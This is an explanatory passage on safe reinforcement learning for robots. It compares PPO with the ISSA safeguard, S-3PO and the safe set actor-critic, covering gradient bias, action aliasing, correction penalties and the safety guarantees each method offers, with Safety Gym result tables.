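Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, proved that the learner should use the proposed action. For a policy with parameters θ, the correct gradient of the expected return is

∇J = E[∇ log π(u_nominal | x) · A(x, u_executed)],

where π is the policy's probability density and A is the advantage. The advantage depends on what the robot did, but the term that adjusts the policy depends on what the policy proposed.

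The proof is difficult because projection sends many proposals to the same point on the edge of the safe action set. The executed actions therefore have no ordinary probability density there, so the learner has no log density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues first replace the projection with a smooth approximation that maps different proposals to different actions. The density of the executed action is then the density of the proposal times a factor for how much the approximation stretches or squeezes the space around it. This factor does not depend on θ, so it disappears from the gradient of the log density. They then extend the result to the exact projection by letting the approximation approach it.

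ISSA searches along random directions, so it does not compute an exact projection, but we can treat the safeguard as part of the environment. From the agent's point of view, 6 is then an action that makes the robot brake. Standard policy gradient theory applies to any environment whose response depends only on the state, the action and chance. ISSA meets this condition if its settings stay fixed during training. PPO then works unchanged, as long as it records the actions the agent proposes rather than the corrected ones.

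The running instructions for TairanHe's public code do not specify which action PPO-ISSA records, so they do not show which action it recorded for the published results. The setup uses a bundled copy of Safety Gym's starter agents, and anyone who reuses the code should check which action its training loop stores.

Recording proposals also lets the agent work around a weakness of the projection. Gros and colleagues note that the safe action nearest to the agent's proposal is not always the best safe action. In the pillar example, the robot has to steer by at least 0.6 to either side. ISSA replaces a proposal of 0.1 with 0.6, which sends the robot right even if the goal is on the left. A PPO agent can learn that proposing −0.1 sends the robot left and earns more reward. Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value, does not correct the problem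 this way, so Gros and colleagues recommend searching for the safe action with the highest estimated value instead of projecting.

### Why unsafe proposals can persist

In this example, the agent has learned to steer left but still proposes an unsafe action. Training doesn't favor proposing −0.6 over −0.1, because both produce the same movement and the same reward.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect action aliasing. The paper compares treating the safeguard as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. If the set of safe actions is convex, both approaches have the same best achievable return. They produce identical updates for algorithms with random policies and a critic that evaluates only states. PPO has both features, but the formal analysis leaves it out because of its extra modifications.

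The approaches differ for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. If the safeguard is part of the policy, the learner has to differentiate through the projection, which took 3 to 12 times as much computing time in the experiments. ISSA in its published form can't do this, because a black-box simulator does not supply the derivatives.

A common remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the squared size of the correction. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 8² = 6.4 when ISSA changes a proposal of 6 to −2, and 4.9 when it changes a proposal of 5 to −2. This encourages the agent to propose actions closer to the safe ones. However, the penalty also changes the training objective, so a policy that maximises the new reward may score lower on the original one.

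Markgraf and colleagues tested this penalty on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs per method. Their A2C results are the most relevant to PPO-ISSA because A2C, though simpler, also has a stochastic policy and a state-value critic. The penalty clearly raised A2C's return when it balanced a pendulum or a quadrotor, and raised it slightly when it managed a building's energy use. It slightly lowered the return in the fourth task, where a point-shaped robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The balancing tasks reward the agent for staying near a safe equilibrium, but the shortest path to a goal often passes close to obstacles, so the penalty discourages the agent from taking it. Of the four tasks, the robot task is most like Safety Gym's Goal task.

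### The case against permanent monitoring

If the policy still proposes unsafe actions after training, the robot needs ISSA, and a simulator fast enough to run alongside it, for as long as it operates. ISSA then queries the simulator at least once per step, even when the proposed action is safe.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) make this their main objection to ISSA in *Learn With Imagination*. They argue that continuous monitoring takes too much computation for real-time use and that the policy itself has no guarantee of being safe. Zhao and Liu, who developed ISSA, co-wrote the paper.

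Their alternative is Safe Set Guided State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (S-3PO). It uses ISSA during training, but also teaches the policy to avoid proposals that ISSA would have to correct, so that the robot can later run without the safeguard. The lesson comes from an "imaginary" cost, the difference between the index that the proposed action would have produced and the one that the executed action did produce:

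Δφ = φ(f(x, u_nominal)) − φ(f(x, u_executed)).

The imaginary cost is zero when ISSA does not intervene. When it does, it has already queried the proposed action and its replacement, so calculating the cost requires no further simulation. In the braking example from the discussion of model error, the index starts at zero and changes by 0.1 + 0.05a in one step, where a is the acceleration, and ISSA executes a = −2. A proposal to keep driving at constant speed has an imaginary cost of 0.1, and a proposal to accelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared has a cost of 0.225. The robot brakes identically in both cases, but the different costs let the agent distinguish the two proposals.

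The penalty on the size of the correction also separates them, but it measures the distance between actions, not how dangerous they are. Li and colleagues compared the two costs in a task with four hazards, and the imaginary cost led to fewer violations.

### How S-3PO turns the cost into a constraint

S-3PO limits the largest imaginary cost in each episode instead of the sum. It tracks the maximum cost so far and counts only increases in that maximum. If the costs in an episode are 0, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.3, the increases are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum, 0.3. S-3PO then searches for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected maximum cost is zero. Since the maximum cannot be negative, such a policy would practically never propose an action that needs correcting.

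This is again a constraint on an average, which the agent has to estimate from violations. But here the violations happen only in the simulator's predictions, so the agent can learn from them without colliding.

Each update keeps the new policy close to the old one and is supposed to satisfy a cautious estimate of the constraint. If estimation errors make this impossible, S-3PO makes an update that only has to lower the imaginary cost. It requires the reward to improve only after a set number of updates, so the agent learns to be safe before it learns to perform well.

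The theoretical guarantee for the finished policy is weaker than ISSA's. Under it, a robot in the safe region stays there at the next step only "in expectation", so individual steps can still fail. For example, if the next index is −0.3 in nine cases out of ten and 0.5 in the tenth, the average is −0.22, but the robot leaves the safe region one time in ten. The proof also assumes that the old policy has an expected imaginary cost of zero, so it shows only that an update preserves safety, not that training achieves it.

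### Results without the safeguard

Li and colleagues tested S-3PO on nine versions of the Goal task with stationary obstacles. Six use the Point robot. The other three use Swimmer (three links), Ant (four legs) and Walker (two legs), each with one hazard. At the end of each training epoch, the researchers ran the policy for 10,000 steps without the safeguard.

The comparison methods include trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, and TRPO-ISSA, which adds the safeguard during training but no imaginary cost. The table gives the average cost per episode without the safeguard and the number of corrections per 100 steps with it. All values are averages over two seeds at the final epoch.

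| Task | TRPO: cost | TRPO-ISSA: cost | S-3PO: cost | TRPO-ISSA: corrections | S-3PO: corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 hazard | 0.508 | 0 | 0 | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| Point, 4 hazards | 0.262 | 0.071 | 0 | 17.8 | 1.2 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.521 | 0.087 | 0.171 | 34.3 | 3.4 |
| Point, 1 pillar | 0.241 | 0 | 0 | 31.7 | 0.6 |
| Point, 4 pillars | 0.411 | 0.120 | 0.011 | 20.4 | 1.2 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 3.155 | 0.691 | 0.015 | 35.2 | 2.3 |
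| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.384 | 0.260 | 0.031 | 12.4 | 3.8 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 0.356 | 0.383 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.01 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.240 | 0.354 | 0.344 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The TRPO-ISSA results suggest that an agent learns something about safety from a safeguard alone. With the Point and Swimmer robots, the agent's cost without the safeguard was lower than TRPO's in every task and zero in two. One possible reason is that ISSA slows the robot near obstacles, so the agent reaches more goals if it avoids those obstacles. But ISSA still corrected 12 to 35 per cent of the agent's proposed actions in these tasks. Most of those actions would not have caused a collision, because the safety index triggers corrections well before the robot reaches an obstacle.

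S-3PO needed far fewer corrections in every task except Walker. Without the safeguard, it had no cost in four of the nine tasks and a small cost in three others. Its cost was about twice TRPO-ISSA's in the task with eight hazards, and in Walker it was 44 per cent higher than the cost of TRPO, which never had a safeguard. With only two seeds, the zero-cost results do not rule out occasional collisions.

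Without the safeguard, S-3PO's return averaged 92 per cent of TRPO's. It was lowest, at 78 per cent, on the task with eight pillars, where S-3PO also achieved one of its largest reductions in cost.

The paper's results do not fully support its claim of zero violations during training. With the safeguard on, S-3PO still had a cost of 0.267 per episode in the final Walker epoch, slightly more than unprotected TRPO. TRPO-ISSA had some cost in the final training epoch in seven of the nine tasks, and its cost with Ant was almost the same as TRPO's. PPO-ISSA did much better in Safety Gym. A likely cause for Ant and Walker is that legged robots may not meet the design rule's assumption about acceleration and turning, but this does not explain the small costs with the Point robot.

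The pseudocode for S-3PO also records the executed action instead of the proposed one. If the experiments did the same, the updates were biased in the way described above. The bias shrinks as corrections become rare but would have been largest early in training, when the policy had the most to learn about safety.

### Learning the safety index from experience

S-3PO needs no simulator after training but still depends on one during training. The safe set actor-critic, which Ma presented in 2021, uses no simulator for its safety constraint at either stage. It trains a neural network to estimate how far each action misses the decrease condition:

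φ(next state) − max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

With η = 0.1, a step that starts with the index at 0.5 must lower it to 0.4 or less. Ending at 0.45 gives 0.05, a violation, while ending at 0.3 gives −0.1, which passes. The learner needs only the state before and after each step, including distances to obstacles and relative speeds, which a robot can measure as it moves.

Unlike a collision cost, the index signals danger before the robot hits anything, so the agent can learn which actions are dangerous from steps without a collision. The agent can therefore keep learning about danger near the end of training, when a collision cost would give no further information to a policy that no longer collides.

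The safe set actor-critic builds the decrease condition into the training objective instead of correcting individual actions, so the trained policy acts without searching for a safe action. A second network assigns each state a weight for violations, and training raises the weight where the policy breaks the condition. Ma argues that this can also produce a better policy, because the learner optimises the return over the whole task, while a safeguard picks only the nearest safe action at each step.

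Nothing stops the robot from taking an unsafe action while the network is still learning. The claim of zero violations applies only after the policy has converged, and it assumes that every relevant state has a safe action. Ma relies on ISSA's design rule to satisfy that assumption, so the designer still needs to know the robot's top speed and braking limits.

### What each method guarantees

The three methods protect the robot at different times:

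| Method | During training | After training, with ISSA | After training, without a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-ISSA | The robot stays in the safe region | Same as during training | No guarantee |
| S-3PO | Same as PPO-ISSA | Same as during training | Safe in expectation |
| Safe set actor-critic | No guarantee | Does not use ISSA | No violations if the policy has converged to a solution that meets the constraint |

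The guarantees with ISSA require an exact model and the other premises of the design rule.

A team that trains entirely in simulation can accept collisions during training, so the safe set actor-critic may be enough if the finished policy passes its tests. A robot that learns among people needs protection starting at the first training step, and only the methods with ISSA provide it.

S-3PO can also help a team that keeps the safeguard on. If each search takes 100 queries, then in the task with one hazard TRPO-ISSA needs about 28 queries per step on average and S-3PO needs about 4, including the check of each proposal. This saves energy and computing time, but the robot still needs a computer fast enough to finish a full search within one time step, because even a rare correction has to arrive on time.
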